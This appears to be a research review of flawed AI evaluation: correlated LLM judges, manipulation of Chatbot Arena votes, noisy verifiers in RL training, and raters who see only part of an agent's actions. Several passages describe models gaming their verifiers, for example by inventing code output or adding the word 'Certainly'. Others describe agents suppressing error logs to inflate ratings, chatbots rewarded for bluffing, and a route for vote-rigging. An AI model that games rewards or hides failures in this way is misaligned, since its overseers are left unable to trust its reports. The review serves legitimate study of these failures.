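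*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken them. In the main test, the models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

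The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges on the panel agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% for independent judges.

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem, because models from the same developer had only slightly more similar errors than models from different ones. The most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94. On a test in which judges chose the better of two replies, the nine judges amounted to 1.99 effective votes.

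The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better in every test. It was right on 71.8% of the sentence pairs, almost the same as the panel, and beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two other sets of language questions. But someone without a trusted check doesn't know which judge is best. A judge picked at random would be right on 67.5% of the sentence pairs on average, 4.5 points below the panel.

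The answer key in these tests records the answer most people gave, and people often disagreed about the sentences. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore come from reading ambiguous sentences the same way. Ambiguity does not explain all of these errors, because the judges still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

#### Weighting the judges

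Giving better judges more weight did little to improve the panel's accuracy. When Kohli weighted each judge by its accuracy, measured against the correct answers, the panel's accuracy on the sentence pairs rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone, lowered it to 70.7%. This method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it can overrate judges that make the same errors. Across four datasets, the better of the two methods never closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

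Weights that accounted for the correlations did better on one dataset, closing 21% of the gap, but did worse than a simple majority on another. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get around correlated judges, which goes further than the experiments support. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that in some cases a rule that treats judges as independent has a constant error rate however many judges vote, while the error rate of a rule that uses the true dependence between their votes approaches zero. In practice, that dependence is hard to learn from a limited number of checked answers.

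Panels that average numerical scores are also vulnerable to a single bad judge. If four judges give a reply 8 out of 10 and a fifth malfunctions and gives it 0, the average falls to 6.4. *RoPoLL*, by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, proves that one corrupted judge can bias such an average without limit if the scores have no fixed range, and proposes a more robust way of combining them. The median in this example would still be 8, but a median offers no protection against a mistake that most of the judges share.

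### Votes that someone wants to move

Public leaderboards use votes from the public instead of a panel. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then gives the models the scores that best fit the results. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to interfere with the votes.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took 55,000 real votes on 64 models and treated the resulting ranking as correct. They then replaced some of the votes. In one test, apathetic visitors voted at random. In the other, hostile visitors voted for a model they wanted to promote. The table gives the ranks of three models when 10% of the votes were bad:

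| Model | Original rank | With random votes | With hostile votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

Random votes moved two of the models by five places, in opposite directions. Hostile votes raised all three, by between four and about ten places. (The paper's summary gives "up to 5 places" for both kinds, and some of the changes it prints do not quite match the ranks.)

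Bad votes shift a model's score more when they all favour it than when they are random. A model in this dataset appears in about 1,700 votes on average. Suppose it wins half of them, and bad votes replace 170. If the bad votes are random, its number of wins will typically change by about nine, up or down. If they all favour the model, it gains about 85 wins, or five percentage points. With ten times as many votes and the same share of bad ones, the typical change from random votes falls from about 0.5 to 0.2 percentage points, while the gain from votes in the model's favour is still five. Random votes moved the ranks in the experiment further than this calculation would lead one to expect, perhaps because they also disturbed the scores of neighbouring models.

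A hostile voter first has to recognise the model behind an unnamed reply. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker is the model's developer and can calculate how likely the model was to produce each word. If nearly every word in a reply is one the model was likely to produce, the reply is probably the model's own. This method recognised at least 91% of the model's replies and wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of other models' replies to it. In October 2024, the researchers sent 100 automated prompts to the live site and got past its checks for bots. They voted only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

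Careless or hostile votes are hard to identify once they have been cast. When four computer science students took their time judging replies to open-ended questions, they agreed on most aspects only slightly more often than they would have by chance. A vote against the majority is therefore weak evidence of carelessness or bad faith. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how each user ranks the models overall, since honest people agree more about models than about single replies. This could expose people who vote at random, but a hostile voter could avoid detection by voting honestly whenever the model they want to promote isn't involved.

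### Good items from mostly hostile raters

If most raters are hostile, a majority vote favours whatever they choose. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) prove in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that the person in charge can still find good items if they check a small number themselves.

Imagine an online course in which thousands of students grade each other's essays, and a teacher wants to find the best 10%. Only 30% of the students grade reliably. The others may work together, know exactly how the reliable students grade, and grade some essays correctly to gain credibility. The method has three steps:

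1. Each student grades a few randomly assigned essays. Any two students will rarely have an essay in common, so the method can't simply compare them in pairs.
2. An algorithm predicts which essays each student would put in the top 10%. It fits these predictions to the grades while limiting how many different patterns of opinion the students can have. Reliable students broadly agree, so their predicted lists come out much alike.
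3. The teacher grades a random sample of essays. The algorithm compares the results with the predicted lists of a few dozen randomly chosen students, and keeps the list that fits best.

At most three separate groups can each contain 30% of the students, so the teacher has few large groups to tell apart by grading. If the teacher grades 100 essays, about ten will belong to the true top 10%. A reliable student's list should include most of those ten, while a list of essays picked for unrelated reasons would include about one.

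Without the teacher's grades, the problem would have no solution. A hostile group as large as the reliable one could copy its behaviour exactly but swap the essays around, and its grades would look equally consistent. As in the proof by Kearns and Li, more data would not help. A few trusted grades let the teacher tell the two groups apart. The teacher should choose the essays at random and grade them after the students have finished, because students who knew which essays would be checked could grade those honestly and cheat on the rest.

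The method also limits each student's list to 10% of the essays. Otherwise a student who gave top marks to half of them would have more influence than an honest student who gave top marks to only a few.

Let α be the share of reliable raters, β the share of items wanted, and ε the acceptable loss in average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the person in charge has to check about 1/(βε²) items, and each rater has to grade about 1/(βα³ε⁴). When there are as many items as raters, neither number grows with the size of the crowd. For α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the person in charge would check about 250 items, which is practical, but each rater would have to grade about 230,000, which is not. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number for raters can probably be lowered, so the theorem is better evidence of what a few trusted checks can do than of how much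 work a real system would need.

The theorem allows reliable raters to be harsh or lenient, but they must put the items in roughly the right order and make independent errors. Language models that share blind spots do not meet these conditions. The trusted checks may show that the models' ranking is poor, but the method can replace it only if some group of raters has a better one. The method also requires someone who can recognise a good item, which is harder when the items come from a system more capable than the people checking them.

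## Training a model against a flawed reward

Errors in an answer key affect only a model's score when the key is used for testing, but they also change what the model learns when the key is used to compute a training reward.

### Learning from a group of answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a standard way to improve language models at mathematics and programming. It repeats three steps:

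1. The model writes several answers to one question (between 4 and 16 in most of the experiments below).
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), measures how far each answer lies above or below its group's average:

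advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight answers are right and the verifier makes no mistakes, the average reward is 0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### How random errors weaken the reward

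Suppose the verifier errs at random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then gets an average reward of 1 − false negative rate, and a wrong answer gets an average reward equal to the false positive rate. The difference between the two is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate,

which is Youden's J, the factor by which a judge's errors shrink the gaps between models' scores. Subtracting the group average doesn't change this difference. If both error rates equal η, J is the familiar 1 − 2η.

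Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second effect. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the expected gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. They then follow b, the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

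rate of change of b = −s × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²,

where s is the step size. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides what happens:

- If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear.
- If J is zero, there is no systematic change.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers become more common until they take over.

According to this analysis, noise with a positive J slows learning but doesn't change the final result. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps. In learning from labels, halving the signal quadruples the data needed. The increase is smaller here because the analysis tracks average changes and ignores random variation in small groups. Noise also makes the last errors harder to remove. Late in training, cutting the share of wrong answers to a tenth of its current level multiplies the total number of steps by about three with a perfect verifier,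 but by ten if the verifier rejects some right answers.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming problems. They ran each program to get a true verdict, flipped some verdicts at random, and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
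|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of change. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't establish that noise affects only the speed of learning. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly fast for such a small negative value. One possible reason is that the software cut off some answers that grew too long and scored them as wrong, which would have lowered J further.

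At J = 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. The formula suggests that this is because false positives add far more variation to the rewards while most of the model's answers are wrong. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, J/σ is 3.0 with a perfect verifier, 1.6 if the verifier rejects 70% of right answers, and 0.7 if it accepts 70% of wrong ones. Rad and colleagues instead connect the result to the speed of learning late in training, but by that explanation the verifier that never rejects a right answer would do better.

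#### When noise lowers the final accuracy

Many training runs include a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors in the reward move this balance point towards the original model, so the final accuracy is lower however long training lasts.

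If a model answers a question correctly half the time before training, training with a strong penalty (a weight of 2 in the formula) and a perfect verifier raises this to 76%. A verifier that flips 20% of its verdicts at random raises it only to 65%. Rad and colleagues also find that a penalty leads to an intermediate balance, but they switched the penalty off in their experiment.

### Random errors in practice

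Experiments have given widely different results for how much random noise a model can tolerate. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of the questions, so that every right answer to those questions got 0 and every wrong one got 1. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, the model did not learn.

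Llama-3.1-8B was much less robust. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4. In the experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending mostly on the model. Part of that loss may come from the set-up. The runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty but no clipping, a common limit on how much one update can change an answer's probability. In a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about six points.

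It also matters whether the flips affect whole groups or single answers. Lv and colleagues expected flips on single answers only to slow training, but Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that these flips lowered the final score more than flips on whole groups did. They trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. Without noise, the final score on held-out problems was 88.4%. With 10% noise, it was 88.3% when they flipped whole groups and 86.3% when they flipped single answers. The figure for single answers comes from only two runs, but another model, GLM4 9B, showed a larger difference in the same direction.

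The way GRPO compares answers could explain this. Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so on average the update is 1 − 2η times the correct one. Flipping the label on a single answer can create an update where there should be none. If all eight answers in a group are right, a perfect verifier produces no update. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of them, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38 each. With 10% noise, 57% of groups of eight right answers contain at least one such error.

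With whole-group flips, Plesner and colleagues found an average loss of less than one point at noise rates up to 20%, and about two points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these losses. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise includes a loss of 2.9 points.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Some models improve on mathematics benchmarks even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the theory predicts no systematic gain. The gains largely vanished on a newer competition, AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

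Researchers have offered several explanations:

- **Memorised problems.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to benchmark problems in the model's earlier training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the model and argues that such training activates shortcuts to memorised answers.
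- **The training algorithm.** Clipping may make a model's existing habits more common even when the rewards are random, and some of those habits are useful. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that clipping mainly changes how varied the answers are, and reports gains on models other than Qwen.
- **Existing ability.** *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards can help where a model is already strong, including some tasks on which Llama is strong, but not where it is weak.

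Whichever explanation is right, a high score after noisy training is poor evidence that the model learned from the noisy rewards. When Lv and colleagues rewarded the same Qwen model for using stock phrases of reasoning, such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, its accuracy on MATH-500 still reached a peak of 70.2%. Checking the answers added only 5.6 points to that peak. Reversing 40% of the rewards removed 3.8 of those points, or about two thirds of the benefit of checking, although this comparison rests on peak scores.

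A fair test of noise tolerance therefore needs a run with uninformative rewards, problems newer than the model, and more than one model family. According to Gupta and Joshi, 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model.

### Wrong answers in the key

A wrong entry in an answer key causes the same mistake every time the question comes up. The verifier rejects every right answer to that question and accepts one wrong one, so J is negative. Suppose 10% of the entries are wrong and each matches 40% of the model's wrong answers to its question. J is then −0.4 on these questions and 1 on the rest. Although the average is still 0.86, more training on the affected questions only makes the wrong answers in the key more likely.

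Earlier research built an answer key entirely from a model's own wrong answers and reported that training on it lowered accuracy by less than 5%. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-checked this key with stronger models and by hand, and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. These answers had been marked wrong because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or because the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form.

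They removed these entries and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training with a correct key, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong entries, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

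During training, the model's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong answer key than with the correct one. The model already tended to give the wrong answers in the key, so it found them easily and soon stopped trying alternatives. When Zhu and Kang allowed it several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

Ordinary human mistakes also harmed training. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 62% of 600 examples from a dataset that pairs English questions with database queries. Five models were each 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

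*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for Qwen models. Correct answers in the training key were replaced with each model's most common wrong answer in 96 attempts. The Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost the whole key was wrong. Llama models got high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had learned the wrong answers. The Qwen result may be partly an artefact, because an automatic checker decided which answers were wrong. The common answers it rejects are sometimes correct but written in an unexpected form, as Zhu and Kang found.

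"An imperfect verifier is good enough" and "noisy data is destructive" are compatible because they describe different errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time a problem came up, so mistakes on the same problem could cancel out, unlike the fixed wrong answers that Zhu and Kang used, which matched the model's own tendencies. The two sides also differ on what counts as a small loss. With half the answer key wrong, Zhu and Kang found a loss of just over three points on MATH-500, close to the 3.8 points that Lv and colleagues took as a sign of robustness.

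Plesner and colleagues also found that some imperfect verifiers are not good enough. They replaced the program tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The trained model's score peaked at 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and at 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then fell to 65.2% while the rewards kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones.

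### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A model can exploit a systematic error in the reward if the error is a false positive and the model can produce the feature that causes it, such as a particular word, often enough to be rewarded. The error rate then changes as the model learns.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added such errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could generate unlimited new problems with correct answers, so memorised benchmarks could not affect the results. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four answers per problem. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each model solved at the first attempt after training.

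| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common mathematical format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
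| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The results fall into three patterns, which Egashira and colleagues call delay, plateau and collapse.

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Systematic false negatives also slowed learning, but a model can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and at first nearly all the answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to fool the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. A model can't avoid the errors if the verifier rejects every right answer in a subject, because it then gets no useful signal there.

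When the verifier accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then got a reward of 1, so all advantages were close to zero and learning stopped. The "Certainly" error had a similar effect, as the models put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning. Much of Qwen's rise to a plateau of 64.3% may come from more consistent answers instead of better arithmetic. Before training, it already solved 53.3% of problems when the researchers made its choice of words less random.

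The models began to write Python-like code, rather than just adding the word "python" to their usual answers, and made up the code's output because they could not run it. The verifier accepted these answers, so this approach replaced the step-by-step arithmetic that had been working.

J does not predict this collapse. The "python" verifier accepts every right answer, so its true positive rate is 100% and J can never be negative. J is also close to 1 at the start, when few wrong answers contain the word. The theory of random errors therefore predicts fast learning. This prediction fails because the theory assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, but the model can learn to produce wrong answers that contain the word, which the verifier always accepts.

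#### Predicting a plateau or a collapse

Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger to explain why two accepted words had such different effects. They calculated each answer's advantage with the perfect verifier, then averaged it over the answers that contained the trigger. Suppose two of four answers are right, which gives the right ones an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If a trigger occurs in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A positive value means answers with the trigger tend to be better than average.

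They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one run for each. All the phrases occurred in between 5% and 15% of the model's answers before training. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase that the verifier always accepts | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
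| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases, "reason step by" and "Let me verify", have almost the same conditional advantage but opposite outcomes. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer, and the model stopped using it as it learned to solve the problems. The phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning, even when they were rare at first, and led to plateaus.

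The analysis by Rad and colleagues suggests why frequency matters. Among the kinds of answer that a verifier accepts, GRPO favours the one that is most common at the start of training. A rare false trigger can therefore lose out to correct reasoning, even though the verifier accepts it every time.

The same flaw can also affect two models differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" in training, so the error involving that word did it no harm. But it collapsed under most versions of the near-miss error, which only made the other models plateau. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to improve it.

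#### Fewer errors, more harm

A verifier with a lower error rate can lead to worse training results. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct value with one that accepted them only above it or only below it. The one-sided verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. One-sided errors push every answer in the same direction, while with two-sided errors the rewards for guessing too high and too low roughly balance.

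The effect also depends on how consistently the verifier makes the error. When it accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse. When it accepted them 50% of the time, the models did not exploit the error at all.

The three patterns also appeared with two other training algorithms and with a larger, 32-billion-parameter model. But all the errors were simple and deliberately planted in a single arithmetic task, and calculating a conditional advantage requires true verdicts. Someone who already suspects a particular trigger could estimate its frequency and conditional advantage from a sample of answers marked by a trusted check, though this would not reveal a trigger that nobody has thought of.

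During training, models have learned to exploit errors in real judges to earn rewards for wrong answers. Natural false positives do not always lead to this. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which programming tests let some faulty programs pass. Training rewards rose by about eight points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed and the errors did not spread over 800 steps.

### Correcting the reward

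If errors are random and their rates are known, the formula that corrects a judge's scores also works for single rewards. Each reward r becomes (r − false positive rate)/J, where J is 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, J is 0.5, so an accepted answer gets 1.6 and a rejected one gets −0.4. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

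GRPO would cancel this correction, because subtracting the group average removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1/J. So, as Gupta and Joshi point out, the correction has to come after these steps. If the error rates are the same for every question, it then mainly makes the updates larger, much like increasing the step size. That can still help when a KL penalty opposes the reward, because a larger signal moves the balance point back.

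El Mansouri and colleagues tested a correction of this kind with existing reward models, whose error rates they estimated from data. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 points in programming. A different method, forward correction, needs only the false negative rate. A small second verifier can estimate that rate during training by re-checking about 10% of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction raised accuracy by 10.8 points, from 20.4% to 31.2%, when the main verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with a real rule-based verifier.

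These corrections fail when the errors are in the answer key. With half the key wrong, Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rate and still found no consistent improvement. Four other variants of GRPO did no better, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below a model trained on a correct key. On the database queries, one model did significantly worse with the correction than without it. The correction depends on average error rates, so it cannot distinguish questions with wrong entries from the others, and its larger updates can push the model further towards the wrong answers.

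Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable false positive, but the formula suggests that it would not help. With the "python" error, the false positive rate is near zero at first, so the correction changes almost nothing. Once every answer contains the word, J is zero, so the formula divides by zero.

Repairing the answer key or the verifier removes errors that a correction can only rescale. One method in Gupta and Joshi's survey re-checks rejected answers with a small language model. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased training time by 6%, but its developers did not report how many wrong answers the second check accepted. Higher accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not guarantee a better reward. Another verifier was far more accurate than a standard mathematics checker on such a set but improved training by only 0.8 points.

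### Using a trusted check during training

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed verifier with the perfect one at regular intervals. Doing so on every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays but only slightly slowed the "python" collapse. Preventing that collapse took the perfect verifier on every second step. With 256 answers per step, this raises the number of trusted verdicts needed over 500 steps from 12,800 to 64,000. A program can supply that many in arithmetic, but a human expert could not.

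In most cases, the models kept using the trigger even when the trusted verifier restored their accuracy. They learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which passed both verifiers. The flawed verifier then accepted every answer, so training steps scored by it no longer changed the model, and nearly all further learning came from steps scored by the trusted verifier. The flawed verifier's scores were close to perfect whether the arithmetic was right or wrong, so only the trusted verifier could measure progress.

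## How far to trust a partly reliable overseer

In the arithmetic experiments, a program could give perfect verdicts. Nobody has such a program for judging whether a long research report is sound or whether an AI agent has acted in its user's interest. For these tasks the overseer, meaning whoever or whatever decides if an output gets used or rewarded, is usually a person or a model trained on people's ratings. Researchers disagree about how much damage such an overseer's mistakes can do.

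### The dispute over human ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs. A reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the original model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues that a capable learner will learn raters' preferences along with their mistakes, which he calls "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If people overrate confident falsehoods, the learner will correctly predict high ratings for them, and more data will only make that prediction more accurate. A system that searches for the highest predicted rating will then favour whatever people overrate. Yudkowsky adds that deceiving or replacing the raters would also produce high ratings, and concludes that a system that perfectly learned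 and maximised human ratings would kill the raters.

In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a character called Simplicia argues the opposing case. She cites the finding by Rolnick and colleagues that networks can learn to recognise digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, and asks why biased ratings should lead to disaster instead of a small loss of performance. She also points to cases in which training found the intended rule although many others fitted the data. A network trained on part of an addition table for clock arithmetic learned a method that worked for the rest of it. When a video-game agent learned to run to the right instead of fetching a coin, moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to correct it. Her opponent is interrupted before he can present his evidence, and she allows that both sides may be right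 about different kinds of system.

Simplicia's argument depends on the correct label being the most common one for every kind of input that the learner can recognise. That was true in the digit experiments that gave good results. If most raters approve of some recognisable kind of bad answer, the learner learns their mistake, as the spam filter did with the mislabelled hospital mail. Raters' errors do follow patterns of this kind. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024) reports that how assertive a text is affects how many factual errors annotators perceive in it.

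When ratings serve as a reward, it may not be enough for most of them to be correct. Suppose a chatbot doesn't know the answer to a question. Raters approve of "I don't know" 20% of the time and of a confident false answer 40% of the time, because they sometimes miss the error. A classifier trained on their verdicts would reject the false answer, since most raters do. But a chatbot trained to win approval would be rewarded twice as often for bluffing as for saying "I don't know".

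Yudkowsky's conclusion assumes both that the errors are regular and that the system predicts ratings almost perfectly and searches very hard for the highest one. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, Tyre asks why a slightly wrong reward should be catastrophic. Wentworth replies that an approximate reward is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are far off in some regions, which a strong optimiser would find. Wentworth also notes that Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens if a system optimises hard for ratings, not about whether training would produce such a system.

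Tyre doubts that it would. Training might give a system an aversion to harming people early on, before it has any detailed model of the rating process. For this to keep people safe, the system has to generalise from "stabbing is bad" and "shooting is bad" to harm in general, without going on to treat every rating as a clue to what the raters will reward. Wentworth expects the system to take that further step, because pursuing ratings earns more reward than avoiding harm wherever the two aims differ.

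In the experiments with planted reward errors, models exploited some errors until their accuracy collapsed and ignored others. Regular errors are therefore much more dangerous than Simplicia's analogy suggests, but a learner won't necessarily exploit every one. Yudkowsky's prediction of human extinction also depends on how powerful the system is and whether anyone can correct it in time, and experiments on label noise can't test either.

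### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that raters who see only part of what an AI agent does can reward the wrong behaviour, even if they reason sensibly about everything they see.

In their main example, an agent installs software and the rater reads the log. After installing a driver, the agent can stop, or it can try to install a second program that may fail. It can also suppress the error messages from this attempt. Give stopping a value of 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −(5 + r), where r is the extra harm from not knowing about it. Stopping and failing secretly produce identical logs. If the rater believes that such a log conceals a failure with probability p, the log is worth −p(5 + r) to the rater. When an installation fails, the agent therefore gets a better rating for hiding it if

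p(5 + r) < 5, which means p < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, suppressing errors earns the agent better ratings on average if the rater's suspected probability of a hidden failure is below 83%, and worse ratings if it is above. Only failed installations affect the choice, because successful ones look the same whether or not the agent suppresses errors.

A rater can be too suspicious. Suppose the installation is so likely to fail that the agent should stop after the driver. A very suspicious rater prefers a visible failure to a quiet log, so the agent learns in training to attempt the installation anyway. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the agent accepts a real loss to correct a bad impression. They call hiding the errors deceptive inflation.

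They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the behaviour with the best ratings is not the best behaviour. Let J_true be the true average value of the agent's behaviour and J_seen the raters' average estimate of it. Then

J_seen − J_true = average overestimate − average underestimate.

If the top-rated behaviour has a lower true value than the best behaviour but an estimate at least as high, the left side must be larger for the top-rated behaviour. This means raters overestimate that behaviour more, underestimate it less, or both. The definitions don't require intent to deceive. They compare the agent with a reference behaviour, which provides a baseline for ordinary human error, as co-author Scott Emmons explains in AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024).

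The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, so more data can't solve the problem. The raters in this model also make random errors. They choose the option they believe is better more often than the other, but not always. Unlimited data averages out these errors but doesn't remove the effect of the missing information.

Lang and colleagues show that designers who know what raters believe when they see each log can sometimes work out the true values, and that small mistakes about those beliefs then cause only small errors. In other cases the ratings don't provide enough information. For example, a rater who sees a successful installation can't tell whether the agent had suppressed errors, so the ratings reveal only an average value for the two cases, and a learner could wrongly conclude that suppression is valuable in itself. Describing real raters' beliefs accurately is still an open problem,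 and the proof doesn't establish how often real training would produce the deceptive behaviour.

### Checking an answer after seeing it

Giving raters more information helps only if they use it to look for mistakes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

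Participants without the suggestions were right 74% of the time and those with them 73%, not a significant difference. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Some wrote that they trusted the answer more because they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

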